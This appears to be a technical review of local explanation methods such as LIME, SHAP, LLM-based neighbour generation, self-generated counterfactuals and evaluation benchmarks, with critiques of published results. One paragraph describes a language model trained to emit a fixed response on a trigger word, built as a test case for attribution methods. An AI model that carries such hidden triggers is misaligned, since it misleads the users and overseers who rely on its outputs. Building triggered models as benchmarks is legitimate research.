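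| Method | Fidelity (R²) | Drop in confidence | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| xspells | not applicable | 0.10 | 11.9 |
| XPROAX | 0.88 | 0.58 | 9.0 |
| XPROB | 0.83 | 0.58 | 1.0 |

LIME can only remove "bland", while XPROB can also add "delicious". Cai and colleagues acknowledge this advantage. The larger drops therefore don't show that XPROB ranks the original words better. New words alone aren't enough to produce larger drops, however, since xspells also introduces them and did worst. The R² scores are hard to compare because each method's score comes from its own neighbours, as with ABLE and CALIME.

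The stability test is fairer to LIME. Cai and colleagues put 20 adjectives and 10 nouns into five short templates, such as "very ⟨adjective⟩ ⟨noun⟩", and measured how much a word's attribution varied between templates. For adjectives, the standard deviation was 0.109 with LIME, 0.148 with XPROAX and 0.082 with XPROB. Explanations were most stable with the word counts, followed by plain deletion and then the autoencoder. The test used one classifier and very short texts.

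### From paraphrase to controlled infilling

A large language model can write far more natural sentences than either of these methods. *LLiMe* (Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues, 2025) uses one to generate neighbours that cover all the classes and draw on a wider vocabulary than the original text. It also returns a counterfactual as a set of edits to the text.

Free rewriting makes it hard to separate the effects of individual words. If a model rewrites "a dull film" as "I nearly fell asleep", both "dull" and "film" disappear. If the two words are always present or absent together, and losing them lowers the negative score by 0.6, then coefficients of 0.6 and 0, 0 and 0.6, or 0.3 and 0.3 all fit the data equally well. Collecting more paraphrases of the same kind would not show how to divide the 0.6 between the two words.

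Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, try to keep the fluent sentences while controlling which words change. Their method explains a text in four steps:

1. It chooses 20 different masks, each a list of words to keep and words to replace.
2. A language model writes exactly one sentence for each mask, keeping the unmasked words as they are. For ten of the sentences, the prompt asks for replacements that preserve the predicted class (neutral infill). For the other ten, it asks for replacements that push the text towards another class (boundary infill).
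3. The classifier scores the 20 sentences.
4. The method fits a weighted linear surrogate to the masks and scores.

One prompt produces all 20 sentences. For boundary infills, the masks are more likely to cover words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, because the language model can't easily reverse a review's sentiment if it has to keep "terrible". The prompt also forbids synonyms for these words, since a model might otherwise replace "terrible" with "poor" and leave the class unchanged.

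The weight of a neighbour z is the average of two similarities to the original text x:

π(z) = ½ · (cos_words(x, z) + cos_meaning(x, z))

The first similarity compares the words in the two texts, and the second compares embeddings that represent their meaning. For example, "the movie was great" shares three of its four words with "the movie was bad", so the first similarity is 0.75. If the second is 0.55, the weight is their average, 0.65. The formula has no kernel width, so the user can't make the neighbourhood narrower.

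Each mask now corresponds to one sentence, but the surrogate still has no term for the words that the language model adds. Suppose the classifier gives "a dull film" a score of 0.9 for negative sentiment. A neutral infill might replace "film" with "movie" and leave the score at 0.9, while a boundary infill might replace it with "masterpiece" and lower the score to 0.5. The drop makes "film" look important, although "masterpiece" caused it. XPROB would give "masterpiece" its own coefficient.

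The two kinds of infill also affect the coefficient for "dull" differently. Replacing the word with "tedious" hardly changes the score, but replacing it with "superb" changes the score a lot. The coefficient therefore depends on how often each instruction applies to a word and how well the language model follows that instruction, as well as on the classifier.

### The test on 150 texts

Mihaila and colleagues fine-tuned BERT classifiers for three tasks and explained 50 decisions from each. The texts were film reviews from SST-2, social media posts from HateXplain and sentences from CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English. They used only texts that the classifiers had labelled correctly, and took only hateful or offensive posts from HateXplain and only ungrammatical sentences from CoLA. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the neighbours.

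They scored each explanation by how well it agreed with the words people had marked as justifying the label. The first three columns below give the AUC, the chance that a random marked word ranks above a random unmarked one. The last three give the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when most of the top-ranked words are marked.

| Method | Films, AUC | Hate speech, AUC | Grammar, AUC | Films, precision-recall | Hate speech, precision-recall | Grammar, precision-recall |
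|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 | 0.366 | 0.234 | 0.210 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 | 0.455 | 0.415 | 0.393 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 | 0.483 | 0.491 | 0.402 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 | 0.299 | 0.312 | 0.261 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 | 0.425 | 0.485 | 0.457 |

LIME-LLM has the highest AUC on all three tasks. On the precision-recall measure, integrated gradients scores higher than LIME-LLM on films and hate speech, and SHAP also scores higher on films. LIME-LLM's AUC lead over integrated gradients on films is 0.016, and different results on a few of the 50 reviews could reverse it.

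The paper highlights an improvement over LIME of 34% to 135%. The 135% is for grammar, where the AUC rises from 0.255 with LIME to 0.598 with LIME-LLM. A random ranking would score 0.5, so LIME's ranking was much worse than chance. Reversing it would give 0.745, well above LIME-LLM's score. Reversing LIME's ranking on hate speech would give 0.664, also above LIME-LLM's score.

A ranking this consistently wrong still contains information, but it may have the wrong sign. Unless the user specifies a class, the LIME package explains class number 1. In the datasets' usual numbering, this is "grammatical" for CoLA, "normal" for HateXplain and "positive" for the film reviews. None of the grammar or hate speech texts in the test belong to class 1, but half the film reviews do. Explaining class 1 throughout would reverse the rankings on the first two tasks and leave the film score near 0.5, which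 matches the table. Negating the coefficients would test this conjecture. If it is right, we can learn more from deletion about a real grammar classifier than the example with the cats suggests, because BERT doesn't give every fragment the same score.

Mihaila and colleagues also describe LIME's default kernel width as 0.75. The package uses that default for tables, not text, so they may not have run LIME with its standard text settings.

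On hate speech, LLiMe failed to produce a valid explanation for 43 of the 50 posts (86%), probably because safety filters blocked toxic paraphrases. If its average score leaves these posts out, it is based on only seven. If the average instead counts them as explanations in which all words tie, each adds a score of 0.5 that doesn't measure how well the method works. The failure rate also matters to anyone who needs to explain a moderation decision, since a language model may refuse to rewrite the posts that most need explaining.

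### Agreement with people or with the classifier

High agreement with the words people marked doesn't show that LIME-LLM describes the classifier correctly. The test doesn't measure whether the surrogate predicts the classifier's scores, and it includes no deletion test. It covers only correct decisions, which makes human markings a more reasonable guide, but a classifier can be right for a bad reason. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier identified wolves by the snow in the background.

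The language model that writes the replacement words could also improve agreement through its own knowledge of English. While preparing the development data, Mihaila and colleagues asked a similar model, an earlier Claude, to highlight the words that make sentences ungrammatical. Without access to the BERT classifier, it found 92% of the words people had marked, and 85% of its choices were correct.

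The development process strengthens this concern. Mihaila and colleagues refined the prompt's task descriptions on 50 marked examples per dataset, using markings generated by Claude for films and grammar. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients had no such tuning. The main text says two people independently marked the test texts for these two tasks, but the appendix says they verified markings generated by a language model. If the appendix is accurate, the test markings may also favour what Claude would mark as important.

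The results depended on which language model wrote the neighbours, even though the classifiers stayed the same. LIME-LLM's AUC was 0.682 on films and 0.659 on hate speech with Gemini 3 Flash, but fell to 0.578 and 0.550 with GPT-4.1, below integrated gradients on both. The mixed kernel mattered less. According to the paper, it consistently improves fidelity, but it came first only on hate speech. Comparing words alone worked best for grammar, with an AUC of 0.622 against 0.598, and comparing meaning alone worked best for films, with 0.697 against 0.681.

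Twenty neighbours are also few for a regression. A sentence of 25 different words has 26 unknowns, counting the constant term, so many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly and the choice between them depends on the penalty. Even for shorter sentences, if the surrogate's typical error is 0.2, the sampling error of each coefficient is at least 0.09, about seven times as large as with 1,000 neighbours. ContextCite worked with 32 altered prompts because only a few sentences mattered. A grammar error can involve several words at once. The test didn't include long documents.

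Generating more neighbours would take longer. With Claude, LIME-LLM took about 23 seconds per explanation, compared with over four minutes for LLiMe, which made about 24 calls to a language model for each text. A more convincing test would use a classifier with a known fault, such as one that treats "sausage" as negative, and check whether LIME-LLM's explanation shows the fault even though no person would mark that word.

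### Language models as explainers

A language model can also replace the surrogate. In *Towards Human-interpretable Explanation in Code Clone Detection using LLM-based Post Hoc Explainer*, Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a few neighbours and the classifier's scores and asked it to explain the decision in words. The classifier, GraphCodeBERT, judges whether two programs are clones, meaning that they do the same thing.

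The neighbours were real pairs of Java programs submitted to a programming contest. Two programs that answered the same question counted as clones, and nearness depended on whether the pairs addressed the same questions. Each prompt contained four or eight neighbours, the pair to explain, and the classifier's confidence scores for all of them. GPT-4 then had to give its reasons and quote the five most influential lines from each program.

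Racharak and colleagues tested ten pairs, running each five times in four settings. They counted an explanation as correct if it named the class that the classifier had predicted, which GPT-4 could read off the confidence scores in the prompt. By this measure, explanations were correct up to 98% of the time, but correctness fell to 78% with eight neighbours instead of four. A fitted surrogate normally improves with more data, so this drop suggests that GPT-4 was not working like one. Racharak and colleagues suspect that the longer prompt confused it.

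They also read 20 explanations and rated 19 as good, although 14 of the 20 contained poorly chosen lines of code. Many of those lines only set up variables or started loops. In one example, GPT-4 explained that two programs were clones partly because both read a file and print a case number. Almost any answer to a contest question does both, whatever the question, so these lines can't explain why the classifier called this pair clones. The classifier was also wrong on six of the ten pairs, and with four neighbours GPT-4 gave a rationale for the classifier's prediction every time.

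Nobody changed the quoted lines and ran GraphCodeBERT again to see whether those lines influenced its decision. Without that test, a reader can judge only whether the account sounds reasonable.

### Counterfactuals for a model's own decisions

When the classifier is a language model, users can ask it how an input would have to change for its answer to be different. The reply is a counterfactual about the model's own decision. Researchers check it by giving the model the altered input and seeing whether the answer changes as intended.

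In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually? (2025)*, all but one of the models could usually produce a counterfactual, but many of the counterfactuals didn't get the intended answer from the model. They failed especially often on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, where a failure could mean that the model misjudged its own behaviour or that it made an arithmetic mistake. The results also changed a lot when the original answer and the request for a counterfactual remained in the conversation, so a check in the same conversation doesn't show how the model would treat the altered input on its own.

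A valid counterfactual can still be uninformative. If a model predicts that a part-time cashier has a low income, changing the cashier to a full-time surgeon will probably reverse the prediction, but it reveals little about where the decision boundary lies. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries (2025)* tested this by asking models for the smallest change that would reverse their prediction. With this request, the average share of valid counterfactuals on income data fell from 97% to 36%. Across all datasets, the models found the smallest valid change only 15% of the time.

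Around 40% of the counterfactuals from OpenAI's reasoning model o3 were valid under this instruction. The valid ones were very close to the smallest possible change. More capable models did not do consistently better, and extra reasoning before the answer did not appear to help.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs (2026)* runs such tests on ten models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, which judge sentiment or whether one sentence follows from another. It measures validity, the size of the edit, and overlap with the words that people marked as reasons for the label. As in the test of LIME-LLM, high overlap alone wouldn't show that those words drove the model's decision. LLaMA-3, Qwen-2.5 and o3 are no longer among the strongest models, and newer ones may do better.

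A user can test such a counterfactual by submitting it in a new conversation. If the model gives the new answer, the user can undo the changes one at a time, as Growing Spheres does, to find which ones are needed for it.

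## How do the methods compare when tested?

Researchers can check a counterfactual by submitting it to the model and seeing whether the prediction changes. Surrogates and attributions have no such simple check, and the scores published with new methods are hard to compare because researchers often test each method on its own set of neighbouring inputs. ABLE's fidelity of 0.91 and LIME's 0.50, for example, were measured on different inputs.

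Suppose a classifier's raw score is x³ and the query point is x = 0. One method samples evenly within 0.5 of the query point and fits a line with a slope of 0.15. Another samples evenly within 1 of it and gets a slope of 0.6.

| Surrogate | R² within 0.5 | R² within 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| Slope 0.6 | −6.7 | 0.84 |

A negative R² means the line predicts scores less accurately than their average would. The inventors of either method could report a fidelity of 0.84 for their own line and a much lower one for the rival's by testing both on the neighbourhood their own method uses. The no-free-lunch theorem leads us to expect such reversals. Researchers with no method to promote can run every method on the same inputs, but they still have to choose a measure.

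### How often explanations disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use methods such as LIME and SHAP at work. Twenty-two almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. Nearly all thought that the sizes of attributions can't be compared between methods, so they compared the top features, their order and the signs of their attributions.

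Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. Four of them compare the k features with the largest attributions:

- Feature agreement is the share of the k features that appear on both lists.
- Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position.
- Sign agreement counts only shared features with the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.

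The other two measures, rank correlation and the share of feature pairs in the same order, can cover any set of features. Suppose one explanation of a loan refusal lists balance (−), income (−) and age (+), and another lists income (−), balance (−) and age (−). Feature agreement is 1, sign agreement is 2/3, rank agreement is 1/3 and signed rank agreement is 0, so whether the explanations agree depends on which kind of agreement the reader needs.

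Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on tables, news articles and photographs. They drew samples until the explanations stopped changing, so sampling noise accounts for little of the disagreement between methods. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, the plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. Han and colleagues found the same split in their own tests. The split appeared even for logistic regression, which suggests that much of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things.

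Feature agreement can also be high by chance. COMPAS has only seven features, and the measure compared the top five, so two random lists would share 3.6 features on average, for an agreement of 0.71. Rank agreement can understate similarity. If one feature moves from the bottom of a list to the top, all the others shift by one place and rank agreement falls to zero, even though the order of the others is unchanged.

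For news articles, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90. Both methods scored regions that people had outlined, and they probably agreed more easily because there were only a few large regions. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. *Order in the Court* (2021) also found little agreement among methods on language tasks.

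In a separate study, 25 researchers and engineers saw pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction and said which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, they picked KernelSHAP in 67% of the cases that involved it and gradient times input in 7% of the cases that involved it. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another third were that an explanation matched their intuition.

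The paper's best-known figure is that 86% of practitioners use arbitrary rules or don't know how to resolve disagreements. Of the 14 people asked, seven had personal rules, five had no answer and two proposed measures such as fidelity. The sample is too small to support a precise percentage, but it shows that working data scientists lacked an accepted procedure.

High agreement between explanation methods wouldn't show that their explanations are correct, since several methods can share an error. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the classifier so that explanation methods agree about it. This may produce a classifier that is easier to explain, but it can't show which explanation of the original classifier was right.

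### Different models or faulty explanations?

Explanations can also differ because the models differ. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) studied networks that predict how authentic people find AI-generated images, in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*. These networks output a rating rather than a class, but the explanation methods work the same way.

They froze the weights of six pretrained architectures and trained a small network on top of each to predict the ratings. They repeated the training ten times per architecture, with different random starting weights and training images. For each version they made maps with Grad-CAM and with LIME, which used 1,200 neighbours that each kept about 70% of the superpixels. The table gives the average correlation between maps from versions of the same architecture. Overlap is the same measure as in the tests of DAX,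 applied to the top 5% of pixels in two maps.

| Architecture | Correlation with human ratings | Grad-CAM, correlation | Grad-CAM, overlap | LIME, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

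Agreement between architectures was much weaker. Grad-CAM's correlations were low to moderate on average, and LIME's were fairly low. Pixel masking, a form of occlusion, gave correlations near zero, except for 0.35 between the two VGG networks.

The correlations within an architecture are high partly because all ten versions share the same frozen features, which Grad-CAM uses to make its maps. Grad-CAM also enlarges a coarse map to full size, which spreads similar values over large areas. Retraining the whole network could produce much less consistent maps.

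Some of the differences between the architectures' maps are real, because accurate maps of networks that use different information should differ. The VGG networks, for example, predicted authenticity mainly by tracking image quality. After Re Depaolini and Hasson removed the effect of quality, the correlation between predicted and actual authenticity was at most 0.03 for these networks, compared with 0.15 to 0.24 for the other four.

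LIME's sampling noise can't explain the gap either, because it also affects the comparison within each architecture, where the correlations were about 0.85. Errors in the surrogates are harder to rule out. Their average R² was only about 0.43 to 0.60, and the variation they fail to capture may differ between architectures. Because masking takes so long, its results are limited to one version of each architecture and include no figure for agreement between versions.

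Re Depaolini and Hasson compared the explanation methods on a single model, an ensemble that averages all 60 networks and predicted the ratings better than any single architecture. LIME's surrogates for the ensemble had an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7, but their maps correlated with the masking maps at only 0.5 to 0.6. Since both methods were applied to the same model, this disagreement must come from the methods. Re Depaolini and Hasson conclude that such maps are weak evidence about how people judge images, which is a narrower claim than saying the maps misdescribe the networks.

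### Testing the measures

Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, tested ten evaluation measures on three sets of satellite images. They added noise to the images or to the network's weights. A reliable measure should give similar scores if the predicted class stays the same and clearly different ones if it changes. The reliability score combines both requirements, and a perfect score is 1.

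| Measure | Reliability | What a good score shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case stability | 0.79 | No small change tested alters the map much | A map that never changes scores perfectly |
| Average stability | 0.68 | Small changes usually leave the map similar | Random maps can score well |
| Randomised weights | 0.68 | The map becomes more disordered when the network's weights are random | A map can depend on the weights and still be wrong |
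| Comparison of classes | 0.60 | Maps for two classes differ | Random maps differ too |
| Removing top regions | 0.60 | The score falls quickly | The filler may cause the fall |
| Attribution against drop in score | 0.56 | Pixels with more attribution matter more | Repeated features can hide the effect |
| Simplicity (two measures) | 0.57–0.63 | The map singles out a few pixels | The classifier may use the whole image |
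| Overlap with labelled area (two measures) | 0.51–0.52 | Top pixels lie inside the labelled area | Any map passes if the class fills the image |

Satellite images make some of these problems worse because a forest or a field can cover the whole picture. When Klotz and colleagues blacked out part of the farmland in one image, the classifier's confidence that the image showed farmland rose from 0.90 to 0.99. The removal test's reliability rose to 0.75 when they removed the least important regions first and filled the gaps with the mean value.

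A reliable measure can still rank random maps above real methods. On average stability, random maps scored about 0.85 and beat every real method on two of the three datasets. On worst-case stability, the most reliable measure, random maps beat LIME on all three. LIME scored between 0.05 and 0.56, compared with 1.00 for DeepLIFT. This measure divides the change in the map by the change in the image. LIME's sampling noise doesn't shrink when the image changes less, so the ratio can become very large even if LIME responds reasonably to the image.

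Grad-CAM had the best overall average, but no method was best on every measure. In *Playing the network backward* (2026), the ranking also changed with the measure. LIME's highest-ranked point fell inside the object 93% of the time, a much higher rate than for the gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients. But when the test altered the top-ranked pixels, LIME did worse than all three, though only slightly worse than the gradient. Large superpixels make it easier for LIME to hit an object but harder to identify which of the object's pixels matter.

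The altered inputs in a stability test also need to be realistic. In *Assessing reliability of explanations in unbalanced datasets*, Vascotto, Blasone and colleagues (2025) studied explanations of a network that predicts frost in Poland. Frost occurred in only 1% of the records. They compared neighbours made by adding random noise with neighbours made by moving each feature about 5% of the way towards a typical record nearby. With the second method, a temperature of 2 degrees becomes about 2.4 if the typical record has 10.

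Vascotto and colleagues measured robustness as the average rank correlation between the explanation of a record and those of its neighbours. Integrated gradients had different robustness scores with the two kinds of neighbour, and the difference was larger for frost days than for ordinary days. With the realistic neighbours, average robustness on frost days ranged from 0.77 for layer-wise relevance propagation to 0.98 for DeepLIFT. They didn't test LIME or SHAP.

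The two kinds of neighbour may also lie at different distances from the record, so realism may not be the only cause. The test discards neighbours that change class, so it reveals little about explanations close to the decision boundary. Robust explanations can also describe a poor classifier. The classifier tested here had an F1 score of only 0.51 for frost, a measure that combines the share of frost days it found with the share of its frost warnings that were correct.

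### Classifiers with known answers

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building a classifier whose workings they know. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) wrote small neural networks by hand, each with one kind of behaviour, and compared attributions with the expected values. The table shows mean squared errors, where lower is better.

| Method | Weighted sum | Features that cancel | Features that interact | Logical AND |
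|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient × input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.094 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.355 |
| LIME, no penalty | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.064 |

Every method explained the weighted sum correctly. Gradient methods did poorly on cancelling features because the cancellation also set the gradients inside the network to zero. KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling estimate the same quantity, so their different results on AND (0.355 and 0.010, respectively) must come from how they compute it. KernelSHAP may have used too few samples. Ten features have only 1,024 on/off combinations, so an exact calculation would have been possible.

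These tests are also good at finding software errors. In one test, DeepLIFT should have ignored irrelevant inputs, but the version in Captum, a widely used software library, had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced the error to a misplaced normalisation step, and correcting that step reduced it to zero.

A classifier's formula doesn't determine a single correct attribution. Occlusion and Shapley values, for example, divide the credit for a product of two features differently, so a benchmark that treats one answer as correct will count the other as wrong. Lee and colleagues derive their expected values by replacing inputs with a baseline, usually zero, so their scores partly measure whether a method follows the same convention.

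How the methods compare also depends on the behaviour being tested. Lee and colleagues trained a language model to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared in the prompt. For the version that did this most dependably, removing one word at a time put all the attribution on the trigger, compared with 67% for Shapley value sampling, 37% for LIME, 14% for KernelSHAP and 4% for integrated gradients. Removing single words suits this test because one word decides the output.

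*WOMBAT* (2026) applies the same idea to chemistry, with models built to detect particular groups of atoms in molecules. These models made no errors on more than five million molecules without the target group. Gradient methods and SHAP sampling clearly beat GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, two methods designed for networks that process graphs. Those two mostly did no better than chance. The paper calls them perturbation-based, but SHAP sampling also alters the input, so the result isn't evidence against perturbation in general.

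Testers rarely know which pixels a classifier uses in a photograph, since it may rely on the background. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) therefore places geometric shapes on crowded scenes from *Where's Waldo?*, where testers can more reasonably assume that the classifier relies on the shapes. That assumption fails if the background predicts the class. When Lee and colleagues paired shapes with particular backgrounds, the share of attribution inside the shape fell from about 95% to about 50% for one type of network. The drop was appropriate because the network had learned to use the background.

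### Can readers predict the classifier?

An accurate explanation is of little use if readers learn nothing from it, so researchers test explanations by asking people to predict what a model will do. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, where the reader predicts the output for a given input, from counterfactual simulation, where the reader sees an explanation of one decision and predicts the output after the input changes. The second is closer to what a loan applicant needs.

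*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tests forward simulation with artificial attributions of varying correctness. A moderate loss of correctness made participants' predictions worse, and further losses made little difference. At 70% and 55% correctness, participants did hardly better than chance. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants predicted the model well. A benchmark that ranks one poor explanation slightly above another may therefore be measuring a difference that doesn't help any reader.

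*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tests counterfactual simulation on a forecasting model. It changes the three features with the largest SHAP values and asks a judge to predict whether the new forecast will be higher, lower or similar. Accuracy was 53% with SHAP values alone and 58% with an added explanation written by a language model, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The study compares these figures with the 33% expected from random guessing. But the correct answer was "higher" in 28 of the 60 cases, so always answering "higher" would have scored 47%. Every judge also saw SHAP values, so the experiment can't show whether those values helped.

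A good simulation score generally shows that readers can predict the model's output on the inputs tested. They may be able to do this from common sense, so a study needs a control group that sees no explanations. The choice of inputs also matters, because the effect of a large change can be easy to predict even when the effect of a small change near the decision boundary isn't. Ribeiro and colleagues' study of anchors found a difference between explanations.

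### Why reports on LIME's stability conflict

Published figures for LIME's stability range from near-perfect to very poor, but they describe different experiments.

| Source | What changed | What was compared | LIME's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* | Random samples | Direction of the attributions | 0.98–1.00 |
| Lindl and colleagues | Random samples | Ranking of ten superpixels | 0.89 |
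| Telnoff and colleagues | Random samples | Ranking of all regions | 0.43–0.98 |
| Re Depaolini and Hasson | Retrained output network | Correlation of maps | 0.76–0.88 |
| Klotz and colleagues | Noise added to the image | Worst change in the map | 0.05–0.56 |

The choice of similarity measure alone can produce a large gap between results. Suppose one run gives four features attributions of 0.50, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, and a second run gives 0.50, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The cosine similarity is 0.998, because the largest value dominates it. The rank correlation is only 0.2, because two small values have swapped places. The swap matters to a lender that must list several reasons, though not to a user who needs only the main one.

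The same ambiguity affects SHAP. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found it perfectly stable on two datasets, where its attributions hardly varied between runs. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found almost no instability in KernelSHAP when it measured the distance between attributions. But on one credit dataset, 10% to 65% of comparisons failed a test based on the top three features. In at least one setting, the top-ranked feature also changed.

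Despite these differences, LIME is usually less stable than SHAP. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) found this on business datasets, and *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) found it on records of business processes. LIME also tends to be less stable on longer inputs. The correlation between its stability and the length of the records was −0.66 for a neural network but only −0.16 for XGBoost, a combination of decision trees. Telnoff and colleagues found that dividing a page into more regions also made LIME less consistent.

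A fair test would separate LIME's noise from its response to a change. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measures how much repeated runs differ on unchanged inputs, then compares that with the effect of dividing numeric features into bins. If two runs on the same loan application rank its features differently, the applicant can't tell whether a new ranking after a small change to her income comes from the bank's model or from LIME's noise.

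## What does a local explanation reveal about the rest of the classifier?

Suppose the applicant receives an explanation with no sampling noise. She will still want to use it to predict how the bank's model treats other inputs, such as her own application with $15,000 in the account. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, revised November 2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues study when an exact explanation supports such predictions. They conjecture that a classifier has useful local explanations for all its inputs only if it is simple, and they prove one version of this for tabular data.

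### Ruling out other classifiers

People usually know something about a classifier before they see any explanation, for example that it is a decision tree. Let F be the set of all functions that fit this knowledge. The score s(x) at the query point x narrows F to the functions that give x the same score:

F_predict = {g in F : g(x) = s(x)}

The explanation E(s, x) narrows it further:

F_explain = {g in F : g(x) = s(x) and E(g, x) = E(s, x)}

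Nearly every explanation rules out some classifiers, but ruling them out may not matter. A decision tree's score is flat except at its splits, so its gradient is zero at almost every input. A gradient of zero for the applicant with $4,000 rules out trees that split at exactly $4,000. Moving that split by a cent gives a tree that is consistent with the explanation and scores almost every applicant the same as the original tree did.

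Günther and colleagues therefore compare the two sets by the scores their functions can give to random inputs from the population. The explanation is informative if, with positive probability, a function in F_predict can give the drawn inputs a list of scores that no function in F_explain can. It is uninformative if functions in F_explain can match every such list, however many inputs we draw. This is a weak requirement, because an explanation can meet it even if it restricts the scores only in a tiny region around the query point.

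### From a slope to a nearby score

Suppose a classifier takes one feature as input and picks a class by the sign of its score. The score at 0 is 0.3, and the slope there is −1. A straight line through that point with the same slope reaches −0.2 at 0.5, where its sign gives the other class.

Whether the classifier really changes its decision depends on its curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. If the curvature is at most β in size, the score at a distance x can differ from the line by at most βx²/2:

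0.3 − x − βx²/2 ≤ s(x) ≤ 0.3 − x + βx²/2

With β = 1, the score at 0.5 lies between −0.325 and −0.075, so the class must change. To the right of 0, the score first reaches zero between 0.26 and 0.37. With β = 2, the upper limit at 0.5 rises to 0.05, so the class may stay the same. Once β exceeds about 1.67, the slope no longer guarantees a change of class anywhere, although it still narrows the range of possible scores. So an explanation can be informative in the formal sense without answering the user's question.

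Without a limit on curvature, the slope settles nothing at 0.5. Consider the function

s(x) = 0.3 − 0.001 · sin(1000x)

A classifier can have a score of 0.3 and a slope of −1 at 0 and still never change class, because its score always stays between 0.299 and 0.301. Its slope is never steeper than 1, so any slope limit that allows the slope at 0 also allows this classifier.

The general proof uses similar ripples. It starts with any function that has the right score at the query point, and any finite sample of other inputs. With probability 1, none of the sampled inputs coincides with the query point, so a small region around that point contains none of them. A ripple inside this region can give the function the reported gradient without changing any of the sampled scores. The proof no longer works if the curvature has a limit, because a different slope at the query point must then also change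 the scores some distance away.

### SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals

The results for other explanations depend on the class of functions in much the same way. For counterfactuals, they also depend on whether the search guarantees a strong counterfactual or only a weak one. A strong counterfactual is the closest input with a different class, and a weak one is any such input, however far away.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
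|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even with bounded slopes; all polynomials | Functions with bounded slopes and curvature; polynomials with bounded degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | Trees of any depth; sums of one-feature trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision 1 | No class studied | Trees of any depth |
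| Weak counterfactual | Trees of any depth; continuous functions; differentiable functions | Trees of limited depth; functions with bounded slopes, given the score at the counterfactual too |
| Strong counterfactual | No class studied | Trees of any depth; continuous functions; differentiable functions |

The SHAP result is surprising because SHAP uses scores far from the query point. The theorem covers the version of SHAP that fills in absent features without regard to correlations. Apart from the overall average score, its values depend only on inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. If the features are continuous, randomly sampled people almost never share one. A deep tree can therefore put each sampled person in a tiny leaf with any score, and adjust scores elsewhere to restore the average, without changing the applicant's SHAP values. The result holds even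 when the score is a sum of one-feature functions, for which SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly. The proof doesn't cover features that many applicants share exact values of. Age is one example, because real forms record it in whole years.

Limiting a tree's depth makes explanations informative because it limits the number of leaves, so any leaf used to fit the explanation is unavailable elsewhere. This restriction may still be tiny. A tree of depth 20 can have more than a million leaves, and a weak counterfactual uses only one. If the user knows only the depth limit, the counterfactual does not restrict the tree's scores on a million random inputs.

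Search methods such as Growing Spheres return weak counterfactuals, since they can't guarantee that no closer counterfactual exists. A strong counterfactual guarantees that every closer input keeps the original class. Those closer inputs are all on the applicant's side of the boundary, so even with a strong counterfactual at $14,000, she wouldn't know whether $15,000 is enough.

The bank could answer that question with a weak counterfactual if it also reported the counterfactual's score and a bound on the slope. Suppose the score at $14,000 is 0.53, the threshold is 0.50, and a $1,000 difference in balance never changes the score by more than 0.02. The model would then approve her at any balance within $1,500 of $14,000, if her age and income stayed the same. But she needs two years to save the money, so the bank would also have to bound the effect of age for the guarantee to cover her.

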